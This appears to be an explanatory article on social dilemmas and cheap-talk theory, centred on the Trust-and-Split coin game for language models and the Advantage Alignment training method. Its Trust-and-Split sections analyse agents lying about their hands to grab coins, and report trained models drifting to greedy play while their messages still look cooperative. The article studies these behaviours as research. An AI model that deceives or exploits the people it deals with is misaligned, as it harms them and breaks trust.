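# Social dilemmas in which agents must communicate to reach high total welfare: how such environments are built and what they show

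## Social dilemmas, total welfare and what it means for talking to be necessary

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off if everyone does. For example, villagers who share a forest each profit from every extra tree they cut down, but the forest degrades if they all cut down too many. Researchers study such situations as games, with a list of permitted moves and a number of points for every outcome. The players, or agents, may be people, neural networks that learn by trial and error, or language models that write to one another in English. In some of these games, the group can score well only if its members talk. To check whether this is true of a particular game, researchers have to work out how well the agents could do without talking. Whether selfish agents would have any reason to believe one another is a separate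 and often harder question.

### The dilemma

The smallest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses these payoffs, with the first agent's points first (the totals are added here):

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 5 (total 5) |
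| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 (total 5) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

An agent scores higher by defecting whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) generalise the pattern to any number of agents. In their definition, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting raises the group total whatever the others do, an individual can still gain by defecting, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. They call the dilemma strict if defecting always benefits the individual, as in the table, and partial if it does so only against some choices by the others. The Stag Hunt is partial: two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who expects to be alone does better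 hunting smaller animals. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the definition to games with many steps, where cooperating means following a whole policy (a rule for choosing moves) rather than making a single choice.

The group total, or collective welfare, is the sum of all agents' payoffs. It ignores how payoffs are distributed, so an even split of 3 and 3 counts the same as 6 and 0. If collective welfare were instead the payoff of the worst-off agent, the Prisoner's Dilemma would not be a social dilemma under the definition above, because a lone cooperator lowers the minimum payoff from 1 to 0.

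Agents who expect to meet again can also reward and punish each other. Suppose both play "grim trigger": cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. Cooperating forever is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth $5+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is at least as good when $\gamma \ge 1/2$. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is more forgiving and so needs a higher $\gamma$. Garrido-Merchán calculates a threshold of 2/3, below which a partner can profit by alternating between defection and cooperation.

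So reciprocity can sustain full cooperation without communication, but it has two weaknesses. First, if everyone knows which round is the last, selfish agents defect in it because no later round remains in which to punish them. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start. Second, if there is no known last round, cooperation is only one of many equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, implies that sufficiently patient agents in this game can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 each in equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so agents may well need to talk to settle on which one to play.

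### When words are worth believing

Most of the messages in these games are what economists call cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as communication that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be verified. They argue that such talk can be useful even though lying carries no direct penalty, but that it does not reliably lead people to an efficient outcome.

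Their first example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer does not know, and wants to put her in a demanding job only if her ability is high. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so she tells the employer her ability and the employer believes her. If the demanding job instead pays so well that Sally wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the claim carries no information. Only Sally's incentives differ between the two cases, since the communication channel is the same.

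Most interesting situations lie between those two, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse them in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the simplest version of their model, a sender privately observes a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely, and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The receiver wants an action equal to the number, and the sender wants one that is higher by a fixed bias $b$. The receiver can't trust exact reports, because the sender would always exaggerate a little. Vague reports such as "low" or "high" can still be credible, because the sender could exaggerate only by saying "high" when the number is low, and that would raise the action too far even for the sender.

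The arithmetic for two messages is short. Let the boundary between "low" and "high" be $t$. On hearing "low" the receiver picks the middle of the lower interval, $t/2$, and on hearing "high" the middle of the upper one, $(1+t)/2$. A sender exactly at the boundary must be indifferent, so its preferred action, $t+b$, has to lie halfway between those two. That gives $t = 1/2 - 2b$. With a bias of 0.1 the boundary sits at 0.3. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, the lower interval vanishes, and nothing informative is left to say. In general $N$ distinct messages can survive only if $2bN(N-1)<1$, so a bias of 0.05 permits three. A wider channel doesn't help, since the limit comes from the conflict of interest. (Decades later Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

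Wolitzky (2024) notes in the lecture *Cheap Talk* that full disclosure is possible when sender and receiver want the same thing, but that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as one in which no information is shared.

Shared interests still don't guarantee communication. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender, having no influence, might as well send noise. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd as a prediction about people who share a language, since people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to deceive. That seems right for people, and plausibly for language models, but it applies much less to networks that have to invent their signals, which start with no usual meaning. If such networks finish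 training without using their channel, they may have settled into an equilibrium that is bad for the group.

Talk about plans raises an extra difficulty, because the speaker can still change course. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to the second restaurant", said to a friend who wants to dine together, passes both tests. "I will cooperate", said in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, fails both, because the speaker does better by defecting and wants the partner to cooperate either way. In the Stag Hunt, a promise to hunt the stag is self-committing but, with some payoffs, not self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to catch rabbits may prefer that the other hunt the stag. The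 game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk should therefore achieve nothing with such payoffs, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talking first helped the firms coordinate, but they could not do so perfectly if there was even a small conflict over who should enter.

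### Measuring what talk could add

Whether agents will talk honestly is one question. How much honest talk could be worth is another, and it has a cleaner answer. Let a plan $\sigma$ be a complete set of rules, one for each agent, and let $r_i$ be the payoff of agent $i$. The best silent score is the highest expected collective welfare over all plans that use no messages:

$$W_{\text{silent}}=\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma_{\text{silent}}}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\Big].$$

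Allow messages, and the set of plans grows:

$$W_{\text{talk}}=\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma_{\text{talk}}}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\Big],\qquad \text{gain from talking}=W_{\text{talk}}-W_{\text{silent}}.$$

If messages are free, the gain is never negative, because agents can always ignore the channel. Both maxima range over everything the agents could do, including things no selfish agent would do. This amounts to treating the group as an obedient team with one shared reward, so results about teams apply. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) uses the same convention for teams with a channel, where each agent's plan has a part for acting and a part for communicating, and the best joint plan maximises over both. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that some best plan for such a team is deterministic, so in a small game one can find the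 best score without messages by checking every deterministic plan. It also cites a 2002 result by Pynadath and Tambe that sharing every observation is optimal when messages are free and instantaneous. The team can then do as well as a single planner who sees everything, which makes the best score with messages easy to find too.

For example, suppose two agents each receive a private bit, 0 or 1, from a fair coin. Each then names a number. If both name the sum of the two bits, each earns 1 point; otherwise neither earns anything.

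Without talking, an agent holding 0 knows only that the sum is 0 or 1, and an agent holding 1 knows only that it is 1 or 2. Whatever number the agent names is right for at most one of the partner's two possible bits. Each agent is therefore right at most half the time, so both are right together at most half the time. They reach this limit by always naming 1, so the best score without talking is $\tfrac12\times 2=1$. With one message each, both agents learn the sum and the total is 2. Talking therefore adds 1, which is half of the maximum total.

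Here each agent lacks exactly one bit of information about its own best move. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) has a similar theorem for teams in general. It relates how much a team loses by not communicating to the information about each agent's best action that is in the full state of the world but not in the agent's own observation.

Talking also adds little in this example if the agents keep the same bits for ten rounds and can see each other's answers. In the first round, each names twice its own bit. This plan also succeeds half the time, and it reveals both bits. The agents are then right in every later round, for an expected total of 19 out of 20 without a single message. The best silent score therefore has to account for information carried by moves. A designer who wants talk to matter in every round should draw fresh bits each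 time. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe trained networks that passed information in a subtler way, through the number of turns they took before ending the game, whatever the messages contained.

### Two senses of "necessary"

The rules of the one-bit game make communication necessary. The information is split between the agents, so they can't do better than half without talking, however intelligent or well-meaning they are. Trust-and-Split, a coin-splitting game for language models from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), is a game of this type.

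The Prisoner's Dilemma does not require communication to reach the highest total welfare. Two silent agents who both cooperate collect 6 between them, the highest total in the table, so talking cannot raise the maximum. Yet selfish agents who play once will end up with a total of 2. If agents in such a game do much better when they can talk, then communication is necessary in practice, and it supplies trust or a common plan rather than missing information. Experiments in which human groups share a resource, with and without discussion, test for this kind of necessity.

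Poor results when agents cannot communicate do not by themselves show that communication is the remedy. Willis and colleagues trained agents to harvest apples that regrow only if some are left on the patch. Groups of two to four learned to keep the harvest going, but in groups of five to seven each agent took too much and the harvest collapsed. The researchers remedied this by having agents share part of their rewards, without any messages. Only a comparison of results with and without a communication channel can show that communication makes the difference.

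Even when talking could raise total welfare a lot, selfish agents may not achieve that gain. Consider a version of the one-bit game in which each agent gets 4 if both name the sum, but if only one names it, that agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Honest messages allow a total of 8. Without messages, the best total is 5, which the agents get if one always names 1 and the other names twice its own bit, because exactly one of them is then right every time. Talking can therefore add 3. But an agent that names the sum earns more if its partner is wrong. If its partner is honest and believes its message, an agent raises its own payoff from 4 to 5 by lying about its bit. If both lie and believe each other, both get nothing. This makes telling the truth the cooperative move in a social dilemma. In a single round, neither agent has reason to believe the other, and the silent plan worth 5 is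 an equilibrium, so selfish agents can easily stay with it even though they can send messages.

Repeating this game could give agents a reason to be honest. If the bits are revealed after each round, and one lie makes the pair return permanently to the silent plan, each agent then averages 2.5 per round. Honesty earns an agent at least as much as lying if $4/(1-\gamma)\ge 5+2.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, that is, if the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0.4. Learning agents may still not find this arrangement. Many training methods have each agent treat the others as a fixed part of its environment, which Willis and colleagues identify as an obstacle to discovering cooperative policies.

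Researchers who want to study language have reason to prefer games with a large gain from talking, because if silent agents can score nearly as well, a high score is little evidence that the agents communicated. The usual check is channel ablation, which means running the same experiment with the messages removed. Lazaridou and Baroni, citing work by Lowe and others, point out that this check can mislead. A network with a channel has extra capacity, which may have helped it learn even if it never used the channel to communicate. They recommend testing separately whether messages depend on what the sender knows and whether they change what the receiver does. Comparing the agents' score with the best possible silent score, when that is known, is a more direct test. In the original one-bit game, with fresh bits every round, a pair that averages well above 1 point over many rounds must be passing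 information somehow.

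## Trust-and-Split: a coin-splitting game that cannot be played well in silence

Trust-and-Split is a two-player game in which language models divide coins that are worth more to one player than to the other. Neither player can tell who values the coins more without talking. Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues, most of them at the Mila institute in Montreal, introduced the game in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They describe it as a social dilemma in which high collective welfare requires communication in natural language. The rules are simple enough to check this by hand, and doing so shows that the players need to communicate but don't need natural language to do it.

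### The rules

A game lasts ten rounds, with ten coins to divide in each. The players are called Alice and Bob, and a round in which Alice speaks first goes like this:

1. Each player privately receives a hand: rock, paper or scissors. The two hands always differ, so one of them beats the other. (Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock.)
2. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the loser.
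3. Alice sends Bob one message and Bob sends one back. They can write anything, including lies.
4. Both players claim a number of coins from 0 to 10, at the same moment.
5. They receive their coins, and then see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

The players take turns at speaking first, and each can expect to win half of the rounds.

If Alice claims $p$ coins and Bob claims $q$, Alice receives

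$$\frac{10p}{\max(10,\;p+q)}$$

coins, and Bob receives the same with $q$ on top. When the claims add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. When they add up to more, the players share the ten coins in proportion to their claims, so claims of 10 and 5 bring 6.67 and 3.33 coins. Claims of 3 and 4 leave three coins that nobody gets.

This split rule comes from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it for a simplified bargaining game. In older versions of that game, such as the one small neural networks played in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), players who fail to agree in time get nothing. Duque and colleagues wanted every negotiation to yield a reward. Piche and colleagues kept the rule for the same reason, since it gives a learning agent feedback in every round without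 requiring a formal agreement. Without the "max" in the formula, only the ratio of the two claims would count, and a pair claiming 1 coin each would do as well as a pair claiming 5 each.

### Why greed pays

Suppose Alice has won the round and both players know it. The group does best if she takes all ten coins, for a total of 100 points. But each coin is still worth 1 point to Bob, and the split rule gives him more coins the more he claims, whatever Alice does. Within a single round, his best claim is therefore all ten. If both players claim ten, they get five coins each, which gains Bob 5 points and loses Alice 50.

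The table below gives the average points per round, calculated from the rules, for two ways of playing. A cooperative player tells the truth, then claims ten coins after winning and none after losing. A greedy player also tells the truth but always claims ten.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 50, 50 (total 100) | 25, 52.5 (total 77.5) |
| **Alice is greedy** | 52.5, 25 (total 77.5) | 27.5, 27.5 (total 55) |

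This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed adds only 2.5 points to a player's own average but takes 25 from the other player's. The corner payoffs also match what Piche and colleagues measured. Players they trained to raise their own rewards averaged 27.5 points each, and players they trained on the sum of both rewards averaged 49.9.

A player can also lie. In one of their prompts, Piche and colleagues define defecting as lying about one's hand and then claiming all ten coins. If Bob has lost but persuades Alice that he won, she claims nothing and he gets all ten coins. He earns 10 points, compared with 5 if he had told the truth and still claimed every coin, and Alice earns none of the 100 points she could have had.

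Bob is in a good position to lie because he speaks last. He has already heard Alice's hand, so he can name the one that beats it, and she cannot catch him until the round is over. Alice has a harder time lying because the two hands always differ. If she holds rock, her only useful lie is "scissors", which would make Bob give way if he holds paper. But if he holds scissors himself, he knows she is lying. Her rock has actually won in this case, so if he responds by claiming ten coins, she loses 50 points by lying. Against a trusting Bob who reacts this way, Alice does better to name her hand truthfully, even if she then makes a greedy claim. Alternating who speaks first gives each player the safer position for lying in half of the rounds.

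Since the players see each other's hands and claims after every round, they can punish both lies and greed. Under grim trigger, one offence makes both players greedy for good, and each then averages 27.5 instead of 50, a loss of 22.5 in every later round. The most that a player can gain by cheating once is 10 points, so honesty pays if

$$10 \le \frac{22.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is again the weight on the next round. That requires $\gamma$ to be at least 0.31, well below the 0.5 that grim trigger needs in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The large gap between 10 points and 1 point per coin is what makes cooperation so easy to sustain. If coins were worth only 3 points to the winner, the threshold would rise to 0.67.

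This calculation assumes that players don't know which round is last, but the game always stops after ten rounds. Perfectly rational players who knew this would be greedy from the start. The fixed ending probably doesn't matter much for language models in training, since Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length.

### What silent players can reach

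Without messages, two players who both want only the highest total do not know which of them should get the coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the winner and 1 to the loser, so if they leave no coins unclaimed, the total is $10+9w$, where $w$ is the number of coins that go to the winner. But neither player knows who the winner is. A player with rock is equally likely to be facing scissors, which it beats, or paper, which beats it, and the same is true of the other two hands.

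If both players always claim ten, or both always claim five, the winner gets five coins and the total is 55. If Alice takes everything in every round, the total is 100 when she has won and 10 when she has lost, which also averages 55. Claiming less raises the total only when the loser does it, and players can't arrange that without communicating.

They can do very slightly better by treating the hands differently. Suppose both players claim 10 with rock, 8 with scissors and 2 with paper:

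| Winning hand and claim | Losing hand and claim | Coins to the winner | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, 10 | Scissors, 8 | 5.56 | 60 |
| Scissors, 8 | Paper, 2 | 8 | 82 |
| Paper, 2 | Rock, 10 | 1.67 | 25 |

This plan averages 55.7, the best score possible in silence. The winner makes the bigger claim in two of the three pairings, which just outweighs the bad result when paper meets rock. A silent player's rule assigns one of 11 claims to each of three hands, so there are 11³ = 1,331 possible rules, and none of the roughly 1.8 million pairs of rules averages more than 55.7.

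Two greedy players get 55, which is almost as much. Without messages, Trust-and-Split is hardly a social dilemma, since selfishness lowers the group's total by less than a point per round. Messages introduce most of the conflict, because they let a player find out that it has lost, and it then has to choose between giving way and grabbing coins that the other player values more.

Silent players can't learn anything useful from earlier rounds either, as long as each deal of the hands is independent of the last. Piche and colleagues deal the hands so that both players win equally often in expectation. If they had instead guaranteed each player exactly five wins in ten rounds, the players could have kept count, and the one with more wins still to come could have taken all the coins. Silent players using this strategy would average about 69 points per round.

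### One message, then two

Suppose next that Alice can speak but Bob can't, and that she truthfully names her hand. Bob now knows who has won, but Alice still doesn't. Their best strategy is for Alice to always claim ten coins, and for Bob to claim ten if he has won and none if he has lost. They score 100 when Alice wins and 55 when Bob does, for an average of 77.5. Alice could claim less to leave more for Bob when he wins, but the pair would lose more points when she wins than they would gain when he does.

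If Bob can reply, Alice knows the result too. The winner claims ten, the loser claims nothing and the total is 100 in every round.

| Truthful messages per round | Highest average total |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| One | 77.5 |
| Two | 100 |

The gain from talking is therefore about 44 points per round, out of a possible 100. By the rules, then, communication is necessary.

The players don't need natural language to reach the highest possible total. Alice has to indicate one of three hands, and Bob has to indicate whether she won or lost. Three arbitrary symbols for her and two for him would be enough, provided that both players knew what the symbols meant. Language models that use English don't have to agree on a code first. They can also bluff, make promises and complain, which may affect whether they come to trust each other.

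### What the hands are for

Rock-paper-scissors gives the players a reason to talk. If each player were instead told what a coin is worth to it, it could work out the other's value, because one player always values coins at 10 and the other at 1. Both could then follow the rule "claim everything at 10 and nothing at 1" and reach 100 in silence.

The hands prevent this because a player cannot infer what its coins are worth from its own hand. Cards with a fixed ranking would not work nearly as well. If the players drew two different cards from a high, a middle and a low one, and the better card won, the high card would always win and the low card would always lose, so only the holder of the middle card would be unsure. Players who claimed ten coins with the high or middle card and none with the low one would score 100 in every pairing except high against middle, where they would score 55. Their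 average would be 85, so talking could add only 15. In rock-paper-scissors, every hand beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so players are equally unsure whichever hand they hold.

Trust-and-Split hides more from its players than most bargaining games with hidden values do. In the game that Cao and colleagues used, each player knows how much it values every item but not how much the other player does, so even a silent player can ask for the items it values most.

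### Split No-Comm, the version without messages

Piche and colleagues also built a game called Split No-Comm, in which the players never exchange messages. They divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls by the same split rule. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its kind, and both players see all the values. The players must value at least one kind of item differently, and the three values must have the same sum for both, so there is always one kind that Alice values more, one that Bob values more and one that they value equally.

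A cooperator claims all ten of any item it values more than the other player does, none of any item the other player values more, and five of any item they value equally. If every permitted set of values is equally likely, two cooperators average 127.5 points each, and communication cannot raise their total of 255. Two players who claim everything average 82.5 each. When a greedy player meets a cooperator, the greedy player averages 141.7 and the cooperator 68.3. Piche and colleagues also report 82.5, 141.7 and 68.3 for players with fixed strategies.

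The best totals per round, calculated from the rules of the three games that they used, compare as follows:

| Game | Both players greedy | Best silent score | Best score with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Split No-Comm | 165 | 255 | 255 |
| Trust-and-Split | 55 | 55.7 | 100 |

In Split No-Comm, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only selfishness keeps silent agents from the top score. In Trust-and-Split they also lack information.

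The public values in Split No-Comm go back to Duque and colleagues, who used them to make a comparison between training methods fair. They were comparing Advantage Alignment, their method for training agents to reciprocate, with a standard method called PPO. Advantage Alignment uses estimates of how well the other agent is doing, and they thought hidden values would give it an unfair edge. Trust-and-Split hides the values again, so the same concern applies to comparisons between training methods there. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that training with Advantage Alignment draws on both agents' rewards, but stress that a trained agent sees only its own private information when it plays. The trained agents can therefore play an ordinary game, but the method still has extra information during training.

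### Why one item and one message each

Piche and colleagues give two reasons for building Trust-and-Split, a smaller game, instead of having language models haggle at length in an existing bargaining game. First, long conversations make training take too much compute, because the models have to play a great many games. Second, they cite work by Liao and others, which found that language models with up to 70 billion parameters struggled to follow the instructions when bargaining over several items for several rounds. A low score in such a game might mean only that the model lost track of the items.

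With a single item, the players have little to keep track of, and one message each is just enough for both to learn who won. Even so, communication makes training much slower. One training run with the basic method took about 48 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip for Trust-and-Split, compared with 12 hours for Split No-Comm and 6 for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Trust-and-Split is so simple that it leaves little to negotiate. Once both players know the hands, the allocation with the highest total is obvious. Each player also sends only one message per round, so if Alice suspects that Bob's reply is a lie, she has to make her claim first and wait until the next round to question him. The game therefore mainly tests whether agents report a fact honestly and then act on it against their immediate interest.

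### The experiment with the messages removed

Piche and colleagues do not report any runs of Trust-and-Split without messages. Split No-Comm cannot substitute for such a run because it also differs from Trust-and-Split in having public values and three kinds of item.

Other researchers have run such checks on bargaining games. Cao and colleagues included a condition without communication because they suspected that a crude strategy, such as one agent taking every item it values at all, might do unexpectedly well. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* (2025), which re-examines a negotiation benchmark for language models, adds a baseline to test whether negotiations can succeed without communication. In games with complicated rules, such an experiment may be the only practical way to estimate how well agents can do without communicating, but for Trust-and-Split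 the calculation above gives the answer.

Silent players can't average more than 27.8 points each, so the pairs that averaged 49.9 must have passed information to each other. The greedy pairs averaged 27.5, no better than they could have done by ignoring their messages and claiming every coin.

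## What language models learn when trained in Trust-and-Split

In the training experiments in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, greedy pairs in Trust-and-Split state their hands honestly, and then each agent claims all ten coins. The agents share exactly the information that the game requires, but this makes no difference to the total.

### Honest about the hand, greedy with the coins

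Piche and colleagues began with naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to raise its own reward and treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment. They used a version of GRPO, a common method for training language models. The model plays many games against a copy of itself (self-play), and each update raises the probability of what it wrote in better-than-average games and lowers it for what it wrote in worse ones. To save computation, they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the unchanged original model.

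Two Qwen models from Alibaba (7 and 8 billion parameters), a Llama model from Meta (8 billion) and a Gemma model from Google (4 billion) all became greedy during training. In Trust-and-Split, the Qwen models scored above the greedy level for a while and then fell back to it. The Llama and Gemma models started out playing badly and went straight to greedy play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began by cooperating some of the time and drifted towards defection.

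Sandholm and Crites found the same tendency in much simpler learning programs in 1996. Language models start out with a good deal of human social behaviour, including a habit of cooperating, but they evidently lost that habit when trained on the agent's own reward.

The models stay honest even though a loser earns twice as much from a successful lie as from an honest message followed by a greedy claim. A lie succeeds only if the partner gives way on hearing it, whereas claiming ten coins after losing increases the loser's reward against any partner. Once both agents claim ten whatever they hear, messages no longer affect rewards, so training doesn't favour lies over the truth. The models probably just keep their original habit of answering accurately, which the training objective's small penalty for drifting away from the original model would help to preserve.

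In cheap-talk theory, this is close to a babbling equilibrium, except that the messages are true. Lazaridou and Baroni's two checks on communication give opposite results here, because the messages depend on what the sender knows but don't change what the receiver does. Someone who read only the messages would think the agents were cooperating.

### Advantage Alignment

Reciprocity would give the agents a reason to act on what they hear, but naive training does not produce it. Duque and colleagues developed Advantage Alignment for small neural networks. The method adds a term to the training update that pushes agents towards reciprocity.

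Advantage Alignment belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence what its partner learns. LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, did this by simulating the partner's next learning step. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment needs only quantities that ordinary training already estimates.

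The main one is the advantage, written $A_t^i$. It measures how much more agent $i$ earned from round $t$ to the end of the game than it would normally have earned, with later rounds discounted. Naive training makes whatever agent 1 wrote in round $t$ more or less likely in proportion to its own advantage, $A_t^1$. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1\right)A_t^2 .$$

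The sum in brackets is of agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more, so it is positive if the game has been going well for agent 1. The factor $A_t^2$ is the partner's advantage from the current round on. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.96 in Trust-and-Split. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term, and setting it to zero gives naive training.

What the extra term does depends on the signs of its two factors:

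| | Partner does better than usual | Partner does worse than usual |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's earlier rounds went well** | Action becomes more likely | Action becomes less likely |
| **Agent's earlier rounds went badly** | Action becomes less likely | Action becomes more likely |

So an agent learns to help a partner when things have gone well, and to hurt it when they have gone badly.

Duque and colleagues derived this rule, which resembles reciprocity, from two assumptions about the partner. The first is that the partner is learning to maximise its own return, and the second is that it chooses an action with a probability that grows exponentially with the return it expects from that action. Agent 1 can therefore make one of its partner's actions more common by raising the return the partner expects from it. This benefits agent 1 when the action helped it, which is the case in rounds where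 $A_k^1$ was positive. Agent 1 can raise that return by treating the partner well afterwards, which is reflected in $A_t^2$ for later rounds. Duque and colleagues drop a normalising factor from the partner's choice probabilities as an approximation, and the extra term is then the product of $A_k^1$ and $A_t^2$, summed over all earlier rounds.

### A two-round example

Suppose Alice has the winning hand in round 1 and Bob has it in round 2. In most games with these hands, both players claim everything. Piche and colleagues divide all points by 100, and on that scale Alice then earns 0.50 in round 1 and 0.05 in round 2. Her usual return, counted from the first round, is $0.50 + 0.96\times0.05 = 0.548$.

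Suppose Alice gives way in round 2. She earns nothing in that round, and Bob earns 1.00 instead of his usual 0.50. Her advantage in round 2 is −0.05 and Bob's is 0.50. Naive training would therefore make giving way slightly less likely, whatever happened in round 1.

With Advantage Alignment, it matters what happened in round 1. If Bob gave way too, Alice earned 1.00, and her advantage for that round is $1.00-0.548=0.452$. With $\beta=2$, the value that the researchers used for this game, the update for round 2 is

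$$-0.05 + 2\times0.96\times(0.96\times0.452)\times0.50 \approx 0.37 .$$

If Bob instead lies in round 1 and takes all the coins, Alice earns nothing and her advantage is −0.548, so the same calculation gives about −0.56.

| What Bob did in round 1 | Naive update for giving way in round 2 | Advantage Alignment update |
|---|---|---|
| Gave way | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Lied and took everything | −0.05 | −0.56 |

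Alice learns to repay generosity and to stop being generous after a lie.

In the first game, Bob lost 0.05 by giving way in round 1, but Alice's response in round 2 brought him 1.00. His discounted return was 0.96, compared with his usual 0.53, so ordinary training would reinforce his generosity without any extra term. The extra term is needed only for learning reciprocity, because once a partner reciprocates, an agent can learn to cooperate from self-interest alone.

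Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes when the agents play an equilibrium. This protects cooperation once agents have reached it, but mutual greed is an equilibrium too. The term would not change the behavior of two agents that have fully settled into claiming everything, so the method has to take effect before that happens.

### Adapting the method to language models

Computing an advantage requires knowing what an agent would normally have earned. Methods for small networks usually train a second network to predict this, but such predictions have often been unreliable for language models. Ordinary GRPO instead has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each score with the average. But in a ten-round conversation, every new message creates a new prompt, and replaying the game from each one would take far too much computation.

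Piche and colleagues instead play a group of complete games from the same random seed, so that every game in the group deals the same hands. For each round, they compare a player's return from that round on with the average in the other games of the group. A player that draws winning hands all game gets no credit for its luck, because the players in the other games drew the same hands. The comparison is still rough in later rounds, because by round 8 the players may have very different histories of trust and punishment, even though the hands are the same across the group.

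Their second change was to draw the opponent in half of the games from a buffer of the agent's own earlier versions. They did this because an agent that only plays against its latest version can become good at beating that version but lose the ability to handle others. Each saved version takes little storage because it is only a LoRA adapter.

The buffer alone does not produce cooperation. In an ablation with three seeds, the researchers kept it and set $\beta$ to zero, and the agents failed to learn cooperative strategies. The strength of the extra term turned out to matter in both directions:

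| Strength of the extra term | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Zero, with the buffer of past opponents | Agents don't learn to cooperate |
| Too weak | Agents tend to become greedy, as in naive training |
| Strong enough | Most runs move away from greedy play |
| Too strong | Agents may inflate the extra term by doing badly themselves |

The last failure follows from the formula. If an agent has done badly so far and its partner is doing badly now, both factors are negative and their product is positive. With a large enough $\beta$, this product can outweigh the agent's own reward. The researchers chose the smallest $\beta$ that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1.0 for Split No-Comm and 2.0, the highest value they tried, for Trust-and-Split.

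### How the trained agents do against each other

Since nobody can write down a fixed cooperative strategy for free-form messages, Piche and colleagues trained their comparison agents. The greedy agents came from naive training, and the cooperators from training on the sum of both players' rewards. The average points per round were as follows (the totals are added here):

| First agent, second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points | Total |
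|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Summed reward, summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Summed reward, greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |

Agents trained on the summed reward play the game almost perfectly with each other, but a greedy partner takes nearly everything. These cooperators average 17.5 against a greedy partner, although the rules imply that honest cooperators should average 25. Both agents' scores are consistent with the cooperators giving way in about 30% of the rounds they had won and claiming all ten coins in about 10% of the rounds they had lost. Lies by the greedy agents could explain why cooperators gave way after winning, but not why they claimed coins after losing. Misunderstandings could explain both, since the two kinds of agent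 trained separately and greedy self-play doesn't reward clear messages.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the total in return for protection against greedy partners. When paired with a copy of itself, such an agent averages 41.6 points, so the pair gains about 60% of the 44 points per round that talking can add. Against a greedy partner, it scores only 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would.

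Someone who has to choose between summed-reward and greedy training without knowing what others will pick faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, because greedy training earns slightly more against a cooperator and much more against a greedy agent. If Advantage Alignment replaces summed-reward training as the alternative, the choice becomes a Stag Hunt. Advantage Alignment earns more than greedy training against Advantage Alignment agents (41.6 compared with 30.0) but a little less against greedy agents (26.2 compared with 27.5). Going by these averages, Advantage Alignment is the better choice if more than about one partner in ten also uses it.

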